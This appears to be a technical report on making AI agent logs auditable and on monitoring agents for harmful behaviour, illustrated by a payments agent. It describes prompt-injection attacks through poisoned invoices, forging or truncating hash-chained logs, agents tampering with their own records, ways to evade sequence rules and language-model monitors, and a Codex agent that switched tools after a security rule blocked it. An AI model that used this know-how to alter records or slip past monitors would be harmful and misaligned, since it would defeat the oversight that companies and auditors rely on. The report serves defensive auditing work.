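| Coverage of the whole run | Lifecycle phase coverage: the share of a run's phases that the record shows | A log that shows a first attempt and a retry, but not the block and the approval between them, gives 50% |
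| Policies that can be checked | Structural policy decidability rate: the share of rules that the record can settle | Four of five payment rules give 80% |
| Responsibility that can be assigned | Attribution completeness: the share of actions with a full chain of responsibility | 90 of 100 payments give 90% |
| Intact evidence | Integrity strength: a level from 0 to 3 | A signed log is at level 3 |

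An action counts toward the coverage rate even if the log holds only one fact about it. A second metric, record fidelity, is the average share of the necessary facts that the log holds for each recorded action. An auditor might need five facts about each payment: the tool, time, status, amount and account. If the log holds only the first three for each payment, fidelity is 60%, even if coverage is 100%.

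The second condition is easy to neglect because a log of successful actions can look complete. In the paper's example, an agent tries to send an email, runs into a policy check, rewrites the email and gets a person's approval on the second attempt. If the log shows only the sent email, an auditor cannot tell a clean run from an attempt to get around the check. A phase may also be missing from the log because it never happened. The agent's program could mark the start and end of each phase to show whether it took place, though the paper treats the measurement as an open problem.

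A system counts as auditable when it reaches a minimum score on each condition. The company has to choose those minimums, and the paper gives no guidance on how. It seems more useful to start with the few most important rules and check that the log has every field they require.

### When one missing field makes a rule impossible to check

Suppose a company requires prior approval for payments above $10,000. To check whether a payment complied, an auditor needs the amount, the times of the payment and the approval, the approver's name, and something that connects the approval to the payment, such as an invoice number. The auditor can conclude that the payment complied, that it violated the rule, or that the record is insufficient to decide.

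The paper proves that a rule is undecidable if any field it needs is missing from all the records that bear on it. This follows because a rule is decidable only if those records together contain every field it needs. Logging more payments without the missing field does not make the rule decidable.

This could easily happen to the payments company, because instrumentation omits tool arguments by default. The company could have a complete set of traces and still be unable to use them to check any payment against the approval rule.

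The proposition is not deep, as the paper says, and it is a little too strict because it treats the list of necessary fields as fixed. If the log shows that a payment was for $500, the auditor doesn't need to see an approval to conclude that it complied. A missing field may also be available in another record, such as the amount in the payment service's ledger. But nobody can recover a field that no system recorded, so the company should write the list before the agent makes its first payment.

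*Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) extends the idea from single actions to claims such as "every payment above $10,000 in March had prior approval". One confirmed exception is enough to refute this claim, but to support it the auditor needs evidence that the records cover every such payment and that each one had prior approval.

A missing approval is harder to interpret. In a hypothetical teaching case from Zhao, a firm's policy lets its agent send an attachment outside the firm only if a person has approved that recipient and that file on a separate authorization server. The server has no record of approval for one email, but this proves a violation only if its log is complete for the period. For another email, the firm lost the relevant hour of the log while moving it to new storage, so it is unknown whether that email broke the policy.

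The agent in the first case had recorded a user's confirmation in its own chat window, which did not satisfy the policy because the confirmation was not tied to an approval on the server. The payments company should be just as strict and require each approval to specify the supplier, account and amount. Otherwise the agent could use an approval for one payment to make a different payment.

*SARC* recommends that the log also show which rules applied to each action, where the software checked them, what the result was and how the system responded. This would save an auditor a lot of work, but the auditor would still need the underlying fields in case the software checked a rule wrongly.

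### Four levels of integrity

*Auditable Agents* defines four levels of protection against tampering with records. At level 0, anyone with access can change an entry without detection, as in an ordinary database table. At level 1, the log is append-only, so nobody can delete or reorder entries, but the entries are not cryptographically linked. At level 2, the log is a hash chain, in which each entry contains a hash of the one before it. At level 3, the recorder also signs entries or batches with a private key, so an outsider can verify them without relying on the company's systems.

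In a hash chain, the code for entry i is

hᵢ = H(entryᵢ, hᵢ₋₁)

where H is a hash function. Real systems use functions such as SHA-256, which are too long to work through by hand. A toy version can multiply the previous code by 7, add the payment in dollars and keep the last three digits. Three payments then give this chain, starting from a code of 0:

| Entry | Payment | Calculation | Code |
|---|---|---|---|
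| 1 | $1,240 | 7 × 0 + 1,240 = 1,240 | 240 |
| 2 | $12,515 | 7 × 240 + 12,515 = 14,195 | 195 |
| 3 | $3,408 | 7 × 195 + 3,408 = 4,773 | 773 |

Suppose someone wants to hide that the second payment needed approval and changes the recorded amount to $9,915. The calculation for that entry now gives 595, which does not match the stored 195. If the forger replaces 195 with 595, the third entry stops matching, because 7 × 595 + 3,408 = 7,573 gives 573 instead of 773. The forger has to rewrite every later code, but anyone who kept a copy of the final 773 can still detect the change.

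A forger could easily defeat the toy function by choosing $9,515, which would leave every code unchanged. With SHA-256, nobody knows a practical way to find a second entry that produces the same code.

Even a good hash chain does not reveal every change. If someone deletes the third entry, the first two still form a valid chain that ends in 195. *BioFirewall* (2026), which describes a biosecurity screening system for AI agents, notes this weakness in its own log and adds that a person with full control of the log could rewrite it from any point and recompute the codes. Either change can be caught only if someone outside that person's control holds the latest code and the number of entries.

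A keyed hash makes forgery harder because the forger also needs the secret key. *Identity-Bound Governance Under Execution Uncertainty* (2026) tested a keyed hash on logs of ten entries. The researchers altered the logs in five ways, such as removing the middle entry or forging a hash code, and repeated each alteration 100 times. The checker caught all 500 alterations. This result is expected mathematically, so the test mainly confirms that the software works. The researchers did not test cutting entries off the end of a log.

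The levels therefore do not run strictly from weaker to stronger. An administrator could rewrite an unkeyed hash chain at level 2 but not a level 1 log on storage that actually prevents changes. In *Agent Flight Recorder*, Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026) consider a hash chain on write-once storage sufficient for internal audits, which seems right. Signing also reveals only changes made after the signature. If the company signs January's log in March, the signature cannot show whether anyone changed the log in February.

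These measures take too little time and storage to justify skipping any of them. The full system that Bindschaedler and colleagues built added a median of 48 microseconds and 512 bytes to each event on artificial workloads. For the payments agent's 12 events a session, that would be less than a millisecond a session and about 61 megabytes a month.

### Keeping the record out of the agent's reach

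All these methods protect an entry only after the recorder has written it. A hash chain will preserve a false entry unchanged, and it will show no gap if the agent never logs an action. Entries can be missing without any deception, for example when an agent crashes after making a payment but before logging it.

An agent's own log is therefore weak evidence about the agent. Ordinary traces are somewhat better because the program's code writes them, not the model, though a coding agent might still be able to tamper with them. Bindschaedler and colleagues note that once an attacker controls the computer, a logging scheme can only protect entries from before the attack and cannot guarantee that new ones are true.

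The best check on completeness is a second record that the agent cannot write. Zhao recommends comparing this record with the agent's log in both directions. For the payments agent, the second record is the payment service's ledger. Comparing the two shows which payments the agent failed to log and which logged payments never took place. A program could do this every night. The ledger also provides the total number of payments, which the company needs to calculate its action coverage rate. But if the agent found a way to pay without using the payment service, the payment might be missing from both records.

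The company should also store the log in an account that the agent cannot access, with a different administrator. The agent's program needs permission to add entries but not to change or delete them. The recorder should hold the signing key, because an agent that could use it could sign false entries.

The company should give the latest code from the chain to someone outside it, such as its auditor or bank. The time between handovers determines how much recent history a forger could rewrite unnoticed. *AuthGuard-R* (2026), a study of robots controlled by language models, suggests a handover after every privileged action when the risk is high and once per mission when it is low. The payments company could easily hand over a code after every payment, because 10,000 codes of 32 bytes take up only 320 kilobytes a month.

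Companies that cannot agree on who should hold the codes could publish them on a public blockchain. Bindschaedler and colleagues measured a cost of $2.30 per 100,000 events when publishing one code for every 100 events. A supplier and its customer will usually find it simpler to agree on an auditor.

### How much evidence there is that this works

*Auditable Agents* offers three pieces of evidence, all from tools that its own research group built. In the first, a scanner checked the code of six open-source agent projects and produced 617 security findings, 269 of them critical. In 64% of the findings, a tool accepted input from the model without validating it. The paper argues that systems with such basic security flaws are unlikely to produce trustworthy records.

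That is plausible, but the scan is weak evidence about auditing. A security hole doesn't show whether a log records approvals, and several of the projects are research code, not products that companies run. The count may also be inflated, since only 134 of the 617 findings were in the scanner's highest confidence tier. A later version of the scanner, run on the AI assistant OpenClaw, produced 680 findings and automatically classed 615 of them as likely false positives.

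The second, better piece of evidence comes from Aegis, a program that intercepts each tool call before it runs, checks it against the company's rules, and then allows it, blocks it or sends it to a person. It also writes a signed, hash-chained record. Over 1,000 consecutive calls, Aegis added a median of 8.3 milliseconds per call, and no more than 23.1 milliseconds to 99% of them. At the median, it would add about 33 milliseconds in total to a 12.9-second payments session with four tool and agent calls. That excludes time spent waiting for a person.

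Aegis blocked all 48 attacks the researchers selected and wrongly flagged 1.2% of 500 harmless calls. At that rate, with 10,000 sessions a month, it would raise about 480 false alarms a month if it checked all four calls in each session, or 120 if it checked only the payments. The false alarms could be an obstacle, though the delay is not.

The third study tried to recover missing logs. Its method uses a secret key to slightly adjust each agent's choice of words as the model generates text, so that someone with the keys can later work out which agent wrote which passage. In teams of four to six agents, it attributed 82% to 87% of tokens correctly. With all agent identifiers removed, the figure fell to between 22% and 24%, compared with 0% to 4% for other methods. A random guess among four to six agents would be right 17% to 25% of the time, so the lower result may mean very little unless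 the measure is stricter than simple accuracy.

The method would not help much with supplier payments, because it identifies who wrote a text, not which payments an agent made or whether someone approved them. A company that uses a provider's model also usually cannot adjust how the model picks its words. The paper has no example of an audit that tests all five conditions on one working system. Support for the framework therefore comes more from its reasoning than from these measurements.

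### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU AI Act has three articles on logs, and they apply only to systems the Act classes as high-risk. *Article 12* requires such a system to be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. The logs must help people identify risks and substantial modifications, and monitor the system in use.

Article 19 covers providers, broadly the companies that develop a system and sell it or put it into service under their own name. According to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs*, they must keep the logs under their control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other law provides otherwise. The European Commission's *Article 26* contains nearly the same duty for deployers, the companies that use a system. A company that builds a high-risk agent for its own use could be both a provider and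 a deployer. Financial institutions covered by EU rules on internal governance keep these logs with the documents that financial services law already requires.

Article 26 covers only logs "under their control", so it does not oblige customers to keep copies of logs from an agent inside purchased software if the vendor holds them all.

None of these duties applies yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July, postponed them without changing their wording. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in certain products that EU safety law already regulates. Guides that give 2 August 2026 for Annex III are out of date.

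Systems already on the market before those dates are exempt from the duties unless their design later changes significantly, but systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. For agents, the exemption may depend on whether a new model or a new set of tools counts as a significant change.

Most agents that pay suppliers will probably never fall under these articles. The law firm Arthur Cox lists the areas in Annex III, which include employment, education, critical infrastructure, law enforcement and access to essential services, but not paying invoices. An agent that screens job applicants would probably be covered.

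Even for high-risk systems, the Act says little about what a log must contain. Article 12 lists minimum fields only for remote biometric identification, so a company could keep its logs for six months and still be unable to check its own approval rule. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) argues that the provider's basic task is to list all of an agent's external actions, data flows, connected systems and affected people. It also concludes that high-risk agents whose behaviour drifts in ways nobody can trace cannot currently meet the Act's requirements. That reading of the law seems right, but regulators have not yet had to apply it.

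Guidance from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) does not fill this gap either. According to Zhao, NIST's draft on documentation, AI 300-1, covers only datasets and models and leaves whole systems to future work. Its draft on evaluation, AI 200-2, covers testing and warns that benchmarks often measure proxies. A draft from the Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes internet standards, comes closer, though it creates no legal duty. It requires audit records that reveal tampering and lists seven minimum fields. These include the action the agent requested but not the action's arguments, so a log could satisfy the draft without recording whom the agent paid or how much.

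### Personal data about suppliers and staff

The text of a payments session contains suppliers' bank details and whatever else arrived in the mailbox. Some suppliers are individuals, and their emails may mention an illness or a divorce to explain a late invoice. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires a company to collect no more personal data than its purpose needs and to keep it no longer than necessary. Keeping every prompt indefinitely in case it proves useful would be hard to justify. The AI Act does not override these limits, because its six-month minimum retention period applies unless data-protection law provides otherwise.

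The records also describe employees. They show who gave an agent a task and who approved a payment, and prompts to a coding agent can reveal a lot about how well an employee is doing the job. Under Article 26, an employer must tell affected workers and their representatives before it uses a high-risk system at work. Where the GDPR requires the employer to assess the risks to people's data, it must also use the provider's information about the system in that assessment. National employment law may add further requirements.

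The company needs the approver's name and the time of approval to check its $10,000 rule. It doesn't need to use those times to measure how quickly a clerk works, and it should tell staff in writing that it won't. Staff who suspect that it does may well go back to using agents the company doesn't know about.

### What redaction, access limits and deletion cost

A company can reduce these problems by storing less data, showing it to fewer people or deleting it sooner. *Auditable Agents* mentions several such measures but does not establish which leave enough information for an audit.

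Redaction removes personal data before storage, so a thief or a curious colleague can't find it in the log. The loss is permanent and can do as much damage as never recording the field. If a program strips out account numbers, nobody can check from the log whether the agent paid the right account. A keyed hash of the number, as in the custom field suggested earlier for payment spans, keeps that check possible. A plain hash doesn't protect the number, because someone could hash every possible account number until one matched. The company should compare each redaction rule with its list of necessary fields before turning the rule on.

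Redacting an entry in a hash chain would break the chain. Bindschaedler and colleagues keep the full text outside the chain, in encrypted form, and chain only its hash and a few facts such as the tool name and the time. The company can then delete the text without invalidating the chain. After that, it can no longer find out from its own records what the text said, but if the other party to a dispute produces a copy, the company can check whether it matches the hash.

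The same design limits access. A master key generates a key for each batch of events, and each batch key generates a key for each event in the batch. Nobody can derive a batch key from an event key. An auditor investigating three events out of a thousand receives three keys, and can confirm that those events belong to the original log without seeing the rest. The recorder hashes the events in pairs, then hashes the results in pairs, and continues until one hash is left. To prove that one event was among a month's 120,000, the company supplies that event and 17 other hashes.

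This suits a dispute over a single payment. It is much less suitable for a general audit, because the auditor sees only the events the company selects and cannot look for a pattern in the other 997. The protection is also lost if a court orders the company to hand over a batch key, since the recipient can then read the whole batch.

Deletion after a fixed period limits both the damage from a leak and the burden of old data, but some problems come to light late. If the company deletes text after six months, an annual audit in January will have text only for payments made since July. Storage costs are too low to be the reason for deleting it, so the company should set the period by how long it can justify keeping personal data and how long errors usually take to surface. It need not treat every record alike:

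| Record | Possible retention period | What the company can no longer do afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Full text of prompts and replies | Six months | Explain why the agent acted as it did |
| Amount, keyed hash of the account, approval and agent version | As long as the company must keep the invoice | Check the approval rule |
| Hash chain and the codes held outside the company | As long as any record they protect | Show that nobody altered the remaining records |
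| Everything from a session under investigation | Until the case closes | Reopen the case with the original evidence |

These periods are only a starting point, and a lawyer should check them against national law. The company also needs a way to suspend deletion. Under the European Union's July regulation, the European Commission's AI Office can order operators of the AI systems it directly supervises to keep all the data the Office needs to assess compliance. A court case or an insurance claim over a single payment could make the company stop deleting records much sooner.

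## Detecting harmful behaviour in agent records

The payments company may now have trustworthy records of its 10,000 sessions a month, but it doesn't know which 10 went wrong. Reading every record would take too long, so it needs a monitor. A monitor is software, sometimes a language model, that examines agent records and raises alerts. It can miss a bad session or flag a harmless one. The share of harmless sessions it flags is its false-positive rate.

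### Why most alerts are false

A monitor that catches 90% of bad sessions and has a false-positive rate of 1% sounds good. Each month it would flag 9 of the 10 bad sessions, but also 1% of the 9,990 harmless ones, which is about 100. Its precision, the share of alerts that concern a session in which something really went wrong, would be 9/109, or about 8%. In general,

precision = b × r / (b × r + (1 − b) × f)

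where b is the share of sessions that are bad, r is the share of bad sessions that the monitor catches and f is the false-positive rate. When bad sessions are this rare, f matters far more than r. Catching all ten bad sessions would raise precision only to 9%, while cutting the false-positive rate to 0.1% would raise it to 47%. The table assumes that the monitor catches 90% throughout.

| False-positive rate | False alerts a month | Precision |
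|---|---|---|
| 66.7% | 6,663 | 0.13% |
| 10% | 999 | 0.9% |
| 1% | 100 | 8% |
| 0.1% | 10 | 47% |

The first row uses a false-positive rate from an earlier study cited in *Content-Aware Attack Detection in LLM Agent Tool-Call Traffic* (Zavrak, 2026). That study trained a classifier on 35,000 synthetic traces and reported a false-positive rate of 66.7% on harmless data. At that rate, about one alert in 740 would be real. One in every 1,000 sessions picked at random would be harmful, so the monitor would hardly be worth running.

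Benchmark scores tend to hide this problem because attacks make up a far larger share of the tests than of normal work. Zavrak's main dataset has 3,797 attacked sessions and only 605 harmless ones. The best detector caught 92.7% of the attacks and wrongly flagged 7.1% of the harmless sessions. Nearly 99% of its alerts would be right with that mix of sessions, compared with about 1.3% with the payments company's mix.

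It also takes many harmless sessions to show that a false-positive rate is low. If a monitor flags none of 300 harmless sessions, its true rate could still be about 1%. Showing that the rate is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 harmless sessions with no false alarms. Most research datasets are too small for this, but the payments company has enough sessions in one month. It could run a new monitor on last month's records without sending anyone the alerts. Since nearly all those sessions were harmless, the share the monitor flags would be close to its false-positive rate.

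A second monitor could check the first one's alerts. If it kept 90% of the real alerts and dismissed 95% of the false ones, about 8 real and 5 false alerts would remain, a precision of 62%. But this assumes the two monitors make unrelated mistakes, which is optimistic because both might well flag a strange but legitimate invoice.

### Fixed rules

The simplest monitor compares one recorded event with a condition and raises an alert if they match. In its documentation, the security vendor Superagent gives the example of a rule that matches when an agent reads a file named `.env`, because such files often hold passwords and keys. By default, a rule only raises an alert, but an administrator can set it to block the action too.

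Rules like this run quickly and need little compute, and anyone can work out why one raised an alert. For the payments agent, the most valuable rule is probably the gateway rule suggested earlier, which refuses payments to accounts outside the supplier database.

A rule catches only the cases its author thought of. Superagent's pattern requires the path to end in `.env`, so it would miss a file called `.env.production`, where a developer might well keep live passwords. Someone can widen the pattern to cover that name, but they have to think of it first.

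Rules can also flag legitimate work. Sophos, another security vendor, describes an OpenAI Codex agent that tried to download a Python installer using certutil, a Windows tool for managing certificates, and was blocked by a rule. The agent tried several variations, then switched to another Windows tool, bitsadmin, about ten minutes after the first attempt. A second rule blocked that too. The installer came from Python's official site, but attackers often download software this way. Switching tools after a block also looks like something a human intruder would do, so a harmless agent that keeps trying could set off several alerts in a row.

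### Rules over sequences of steps

Many harmful sessions contain no single step that a rule could reasonably forbid. An agent may need to read a password file and contact outside servers to do its job. The danger is that it reads the passwords and then sends them to an outside server. Similarly, the payments agent is supposed to create payments, but not after the verification agent has replied that the account doesn't match.

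In October 2026 Cisco released Project Quarry, a free tool for writing rules about such sequences. *Cisco Open Sources Quarry to Catch AI Agent Attacks* (Townsend, 2026) describes it as a rule language for detecting attacks that emerge only across several harmless-looking actions. It reads the whole history of a session, including messages, tool calls, results and MCP traffic. According to Goodtech's *Cisco publie Quarry en open source pour surveiller les agents d'IA*, one rule raises an alert if an agent contacts an outside server within four steps of reading secrets.

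Quarry converts each rule into a finite automaton, a program that moves between a fixed set of states as new steps arrive. The automaton for this rule could be little more than a countdown. When the agent reads a secret, the countdown starts at four, and each later step lowers it by one. If the agent contacts an outside server before the countdown runs out, the automaton raises an alert. Otherwise it returns to its starting state. Each step takes very little computation, so the automaton can check a session as it runs.

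A rule in Quarry can also call a trained classifier, for example to look for instructions hidden in an image. This could help with scanned invoices, but the rule then inherits the classifier's mistakes.

Some companies can write sequence rules in the SIEM they already have. Datadog, for example, lets users define a series of steps, each with its own condition, and the transitions between them. The payments company could start with one rule that flags any payment without an earlier confirmation of the same account, and another that flags a second payment for the same invoice. Both rules depend on the linking described earlier, because an agent may restart between two payments.

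A longer window catches more delayed leaks but also raises more false alerts. An agent that reads a secret and waits five steps before sending it would escape a four-step rule. If one step in twenty is an ordinary outside request unrelated to secrets, a four-step window would raise a false alert after 19% of legitimate reads (1 − 0.95⁴), and a twenty-step window after 64%. Narrowing the condition, for example by ignoring requests to servers that the agent contacts every day, reduces false alerts, but an attacker could still send data through one of those servers.

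### Departures from normal behaviour

A monitor can learn what normal sessions look like and flag the ones that differ, without needing a description of harm in advance. A simple version counts how often each step follows each other step in past sessions, then scores a new session by adding up −log₂(p) for every step, where p is the share of past sessions in which the agent took the same step at that point.

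Suppose 5 of 10,000 past sessions went straight from looking up the supplier to paying. That move has a probability of 0.0005 and adds 11 to the score, while the usual move to the verification agent adds almost nothing. The monitor flags sessions whose total exceeds some threshold, without anyone having to write a rule about verification.

Zavrak describes a more elaborate system, TraceAegis, which compares new traces with templates learned from earlier traces. Its reported F1 score is above 0.94, but it needs labelled templates for each scenario, so it loses some of the advantage of learning from ordinary records.

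Unusual behaviour isn't always harmful. Rabanser and colleagues found that agents tend to repeat similar actions in a different order, so even a well-behaved agent can have a noisy baseline. A new model version could change the order of steps in every session and set off thousands of alerts. The company would then have no useful monitor until it had collected new normal sessions, even though it would most want one right after a model update.

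Harmful behaviour isn't always unusual. If the verification agent wrongly confirms a fraudster's account, the payments agent goes through its normal steps and gets a normal score. A fault that was already there when the company collected its baseline, such as the payments agent always paying one supplier twice, will also look normal.

### What a classifier gains from the text

A trained classifier learns from labelled examples of harmless and harmful sessions, then scores each new session. Zavrak used this method to test how much worse a monitor performs without the text of tool calls. The difference matters to the payments company, which has to decide whether capturing content is worth the privacy risk.

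The main data came from RAS-Eval, a benchmark with 80 tasks involving calendars, alarms, files, databases and web searches. In 82% of the attacked sessions, the attack altered both the arguments of tool calls and the tools' responses. In the rest, it altered only one of them. Zavrak represented each session as a graph with a node for every tool call. Links joined consecutive calls, and also any two calls where part of one call's response reappeared in the other's arguments.

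One version of the detector received only metadata: the tool's name, the length of its response and a number computed from the arguments. The other received sentence embeddings of the arguments and responses. An embedding represents a piece of text as a list of numbers, and texts with similar meanings get similar numbers.

Zavrak measured detection by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. This is the chance that a detector scores a randomly chosen bad session higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1. The same model scored 0.640 with metadata and 0.891 with content, so with metadata alone it scored the harmless session higher more than a third of the time.

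The graph made little difference. A plain neural network given the pooled embeddings, but no links between calls, scored 0.896. Tree ensembles, which combine the results of many small decision trees, did best on the same embeddings, with XGBoost scoring 0.975 and random forest 0.974. So a company that has the text could start with a cheap, well-known method.

The number of false alerts the company would get depends on where it sets the threshold, so it can't be determined from AUROC alone. At the default threshold, XGBoost flagged 7.1% of harmless sessions and random forest flagged 19.1%, although their AUROCs were nearly equal. For 10,000 payment sessions a month, that would mean about 700 false alerts with XGBoost and 1,900 with random forest.

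The gap between metadata and content may be smaller elsewhere. The attacks in RAS-Eval mostly change what the agent sends and receives, not which tools it uses, so they left little trace in the metadata. A payments session that skips verification would be obvious from metadata alone. The harmless sessions also came from eight models, while every attack targeted the same one, GLM-4-Flash. Zavrak found that metadata could not identify that model, but could not rule out that its writing style revealed it in the text. Some of the 0.975 might therefore come from recognising the model rather than the attack. Even so, standard metadata doesn't show which account the agent paid.

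#### How a random test split inflates the score

Researchers usually train a classifier on some of their data and test it on the rest. If they divide the sessions at random, runs of the same task end up in both parts. Each task uses its own small set of tools, so a classifier can do well by recognising the task instead of the attack.

Zavrak measured the effect by repeating the test with no tasks in common between the two parts of the data. The metadata detector's score fell from 0.898 with a random split to 0.640 on unfamiliar tasks, and the content detector's fell from 0.992 to 0.891. A company considering a monitor should ask how the vendor split its test data, because the same product could score very well or very poorly depending on the split.

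#### The attack that matters most to a payments agent

The detectors did worst when an attacker changed only the arguments of a tool call. In one run, a graph model caught 87% of attacks that changed both arguments and responses, but only 37% (21 of 57) of those that changed arguments alone. According to Zavrak, this is because replacing one value, such as a file path, barely changes the embedding.

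A program that compares meanings could miss a fraudster's account number being swapped for a supplier's, because it treats the two numbers as nearly the same. A fixed rule that looks up the account in the supplier database would catch every such swap, unless the fraudster's account is also in the database. Replacing that rule with a classifier because the classifier has a good overall score would be a mistake.

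The detector also uses only the first 512 characters of each argument or response, so its input would not include an instruction near the end of a long email.

Detection is also harder when sessions are shorter and attacks are subtler. On ATBench, a second benchmark with a median of two or three tool calls per session, the best AUROC was 0.784, with a false-positive rate of 21.1%. The payments agent makes only four tool and agent calls per session, so ATBench may be the better guide to the accuracy the company would see.

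Classifiers also need labelled attacks. One graph model had an AUROC of 0.944 when trained on all the RAS-Eval labels, but 0.800 when trained on a tenth of them, which still included roughly 300 attacked sessions. The payments company has ten bad sessions a month, so it would need two and a half years to collect that many, even if it found every one and all were attacks. Training the model on harmless sessions first, which would suit a company with so few attacks, gave no reliable benefit.

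### Finding the step where a session went wrong

When a detector flags a whole session, an investigator still has a lot to read. A detector is more useful if it also identifies the email that contained the planted instruction and the actions that followed from it, because the company then knows which payment to recall and which sender to block.

*DriftNet* (Pinjari and Saint-Germain, 2026) tries to provide this for prompt injection, using a small neural network trained to give each session a verdict and each step one of four labels. If the payments agent reads a poisoned invoice, verifies the supplier as usual and then pays the fraudster, the correct labels are "injection point", "benign" and "hijacked". The fourth label, "failed injection", is for a planted instruction that the agent read but did not follow.

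DriftNet also uses facts from outside the session, namely a list of the people and organisations the user knows. Pinjari and Saint-Germain point out that nobody can tell from a step's text alone whether forwarding a document is routine or a leak, because that depends on who the recipient is. The same is true of payments, so any monitor for the payments agent should have the supplier's record as well as the agent's.

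The test used a benchmark of 12,536 sessions, with no shared task templates between training and test data. DriftNet had an F1 of 0.983 and found the exact entry point in 98.7% of attacked sessions. Among attacks that are hard to notice, it caught 98.6% of cases in which the agent followed the attacker for a step or two and then went back to work, and 93.2% of cases in which the harmful action came later. A simpler detector based on surface features caught 11.1% and 17.1% of these cases, respectively.

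These results are impressive, but they come from synthetic data made by a single generator. The names in the data partly reveal the answer, since simply looking up identities was right 86% of the time. Pinjari and Saint-Germain designed DriftNet's four features about the user's contacts to avoid this clue, but the network could still learn it from the text. They also found that in nine of the twelve attacks DriftNet missed, the step labelled as the injection contained no readable instruction.

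DriftNet flagged none of 218 sessions in which the agent had resisted an attack, though with that sample size the true false-alarm rate could be as high as 1.4%. DriftNet also flagged 2.9% of "hard negatives", harmless sessions that look suspicious. If all the company's payment sessions looked that suspicious, it would get about 290 false alerts a month, but most surely look less suspicious.

#### Mistakes without an attacker

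Ordinary mistakes need a different kind of detector. In *TrajAD*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) took successful sessions and planted an error in each, such as using the wrong tool, looping pointlessly or continuing after the task was finished. A language model then wrote the rest of the session. This produced 63,484 sessions, half normal and half faulty. They trained a 4-billion-parameter model to judge whether a session was faulty and identify the first bad step.

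TrajAD averaged an F1 of 81.8% across normal and faulty sessions. It scored 53.75% on a stricter test that required both the right step and a roughly matching description of the error. Some models scored about 71.5% for the step alone, often by guessing its position without identifying the error, so the description was needed too.

Liu and colleagues don't give a false-positive rate, but the scores imply that about one verdict in six was wrong. If TrajAD were wrong that often about harmless payment sessions, it would raise around 1,700 false alerts a month. When the researchers left all tasks set in simulated physical environments out of training, TrajAD still judged those tasks well, with an F1 of 83.1%, almost the same as with them included. But its score for locating errors fell from 52.5% to 38.3%.

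#### Working back from a suspicious action

*AgentTracer* (Yao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) starts later than the others, once somebody has found an action that looks wrong. It is designed to work back from that action to the text that caused it. It first finds the user's most recent request before the action and discards the rest of the log. A language model then reads the agent's recorded reasoning to connect each tool call to the information that prompted it. Next, AgentTracer lists what the request authorised and marks every call with an unauthorised action, target or condition. Finally, it traces the marked calls back to their source. If that source is outside content, such as an email, it reports a prompt injection and names the source.

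Yao and colleagues ran attacks from two benchmarks on agents and mixed the logs of the successful ones into five months of normal Codex logs, which contained 1,800 requests and 9,000 tool calls. This is closer to an investigator's real problem than a test on attacks alone. Across 600 cases, AgentTracer found the exact entry point 94.17% of the time, and 93.56% of the calls it listed as part of the attack did belong to it.

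In 100 sessions without attacks, the authorisation check wrongly flagged 13 of 369 legitimate steps, or 3.52%. At that rate per step, a payments session with four calls would have about a 13% chance of at least one false flag if the errors were independent. AgentTracer would not report most of these, because it starts from a suspicious action and needs a path back to outside content. But a company that used the authorisation check alone as a monitor would get a great many false alerts.

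The check also flagged 25 steps in which the agent had strayed from its instructions without being attacked. Yao and colleagues reasonably left these out of the false-positive rate, but the payments company would probably still want to know about them.

AgentTracer's treatment of documents could let some fraudulent payments through. If a user asks an agent to pay the bill in a file, AgentTracer accepts the payee and the amount from the file, but not new tasks. That seems sensible, and it would catch an invoice containing an instruction to email the supplier list to a stranger. But a fake invoice that only gives the fraudster's account number would be within the authorised limits. To catch it, the company would have to add a condition that the account must match its own database.

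The table puts the results together. None of them comes from attacks on a company's working agents.

| Detector | Test data | Main result | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost, tested by Zavrak | Benchmark attacks, all on one model | Caught 92.7% of attacked sessions | 7.1% of harmless sessions |
| DriftNet | Synthetic sessions and attacks | F1 of 98.3%; exact entry point in 98.7% of attacked sessions | 0 of 218 resisted attacks; 2.9% of suspicious-looking harmless sessions |
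| TrajAD | Synthetic mistakes, no attacks | Average F1 of 81.8%; 53.75% for locating and describing the error | No rate given |
| AgentTracer | Benchmark attacks mixed into normal Codex logs | Entry point in 94.17% of attacks, given a suspicious action | 3.52% of legitimate steps |

Ranking the detectors by these numbers would be wrong. DriftNet scored best but had the most artificial data, and AgentTracer was given the suspicious action, which is a large hint.

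### Language models that read the whole session

A company can also give a language model its payment policy and the full text of a session, and ask whether anything went wrong. The model returns a verdict and an explanation. This method needs no labelled attacks, and the model may detect harm that nobody wrote a rule for, such as an invoice for work that, according to an earlier email, the supplier never did.

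Models have had mediocre published results at detecting harmful behaviour in agent records. Pinjari and Saint-Germain cite a benchmark on which even leading models had an F1 of 76.7% when judging whether whole sessions were safe. In the TrajAD study, the best general-purpose model scored 70.4% at detecting planted mistakes, and none scored above 10% at locating them. The study claims that general-purpose models can't do this regardless of size, but its evidence for that is poor because the ones it tested had at most 8 billion parameters. Models have also improved quickly, so a company should test a current one before deciding whether to use one.

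A model seems to do better if another program organises the record first. Yao and colleagues asked two general-purpose agents, Codex and OpenClaw, to trace attacks by reading the raw logs. Codex found the entry point in 70% of cases and OpenClaw in 69%, compared with 94% for AgentTracer, and only about half the calls the two agents listed belonged to the attack. In another test, replacing AgentTracer's structured list of permissions with a model's direct judgement lowered accuracy from 91% to 64%. The payments company could therefore give the monitor a short list of questions, such as whether the account matches the database and whether the verification agent confirmed it, instead of asking whether the session looks safe.

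Reading short sessions in full need not cost much. The last prompt in the example trace contains 6,500 tokens, including most of the earlier text. Reading 10,000 such sessions a month would take about 65 million tokens, or $195 at a hypothetical price of $3 per million. Having people review the alerts would probably cost far more.

A language-model monitor reads the same planted text as the agent, so an attacker can target the monitor too, for example with a line in the invoice stating that the finance director has approved the new account. A fixed rule doesn't have this weakness. The monitor should check such claims against the approval records, and it should have no tools it could use to do harm if misled.

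### Stopping an action before it happens

In the example trace, the agent sends the payment 11 seconds after the session starts, and the session ends less than two seconds later. Zavrak's detector needs the complete session, so its verdict would arrive after the payment. A late verdict is still useful if the bank can recall the money. Zavrak recommends the method for audits and investigations and notes that checking each call as it happens would require a way to decide from partial evidence. DriftNet can run alongside an agent, but it cannot block an action either.

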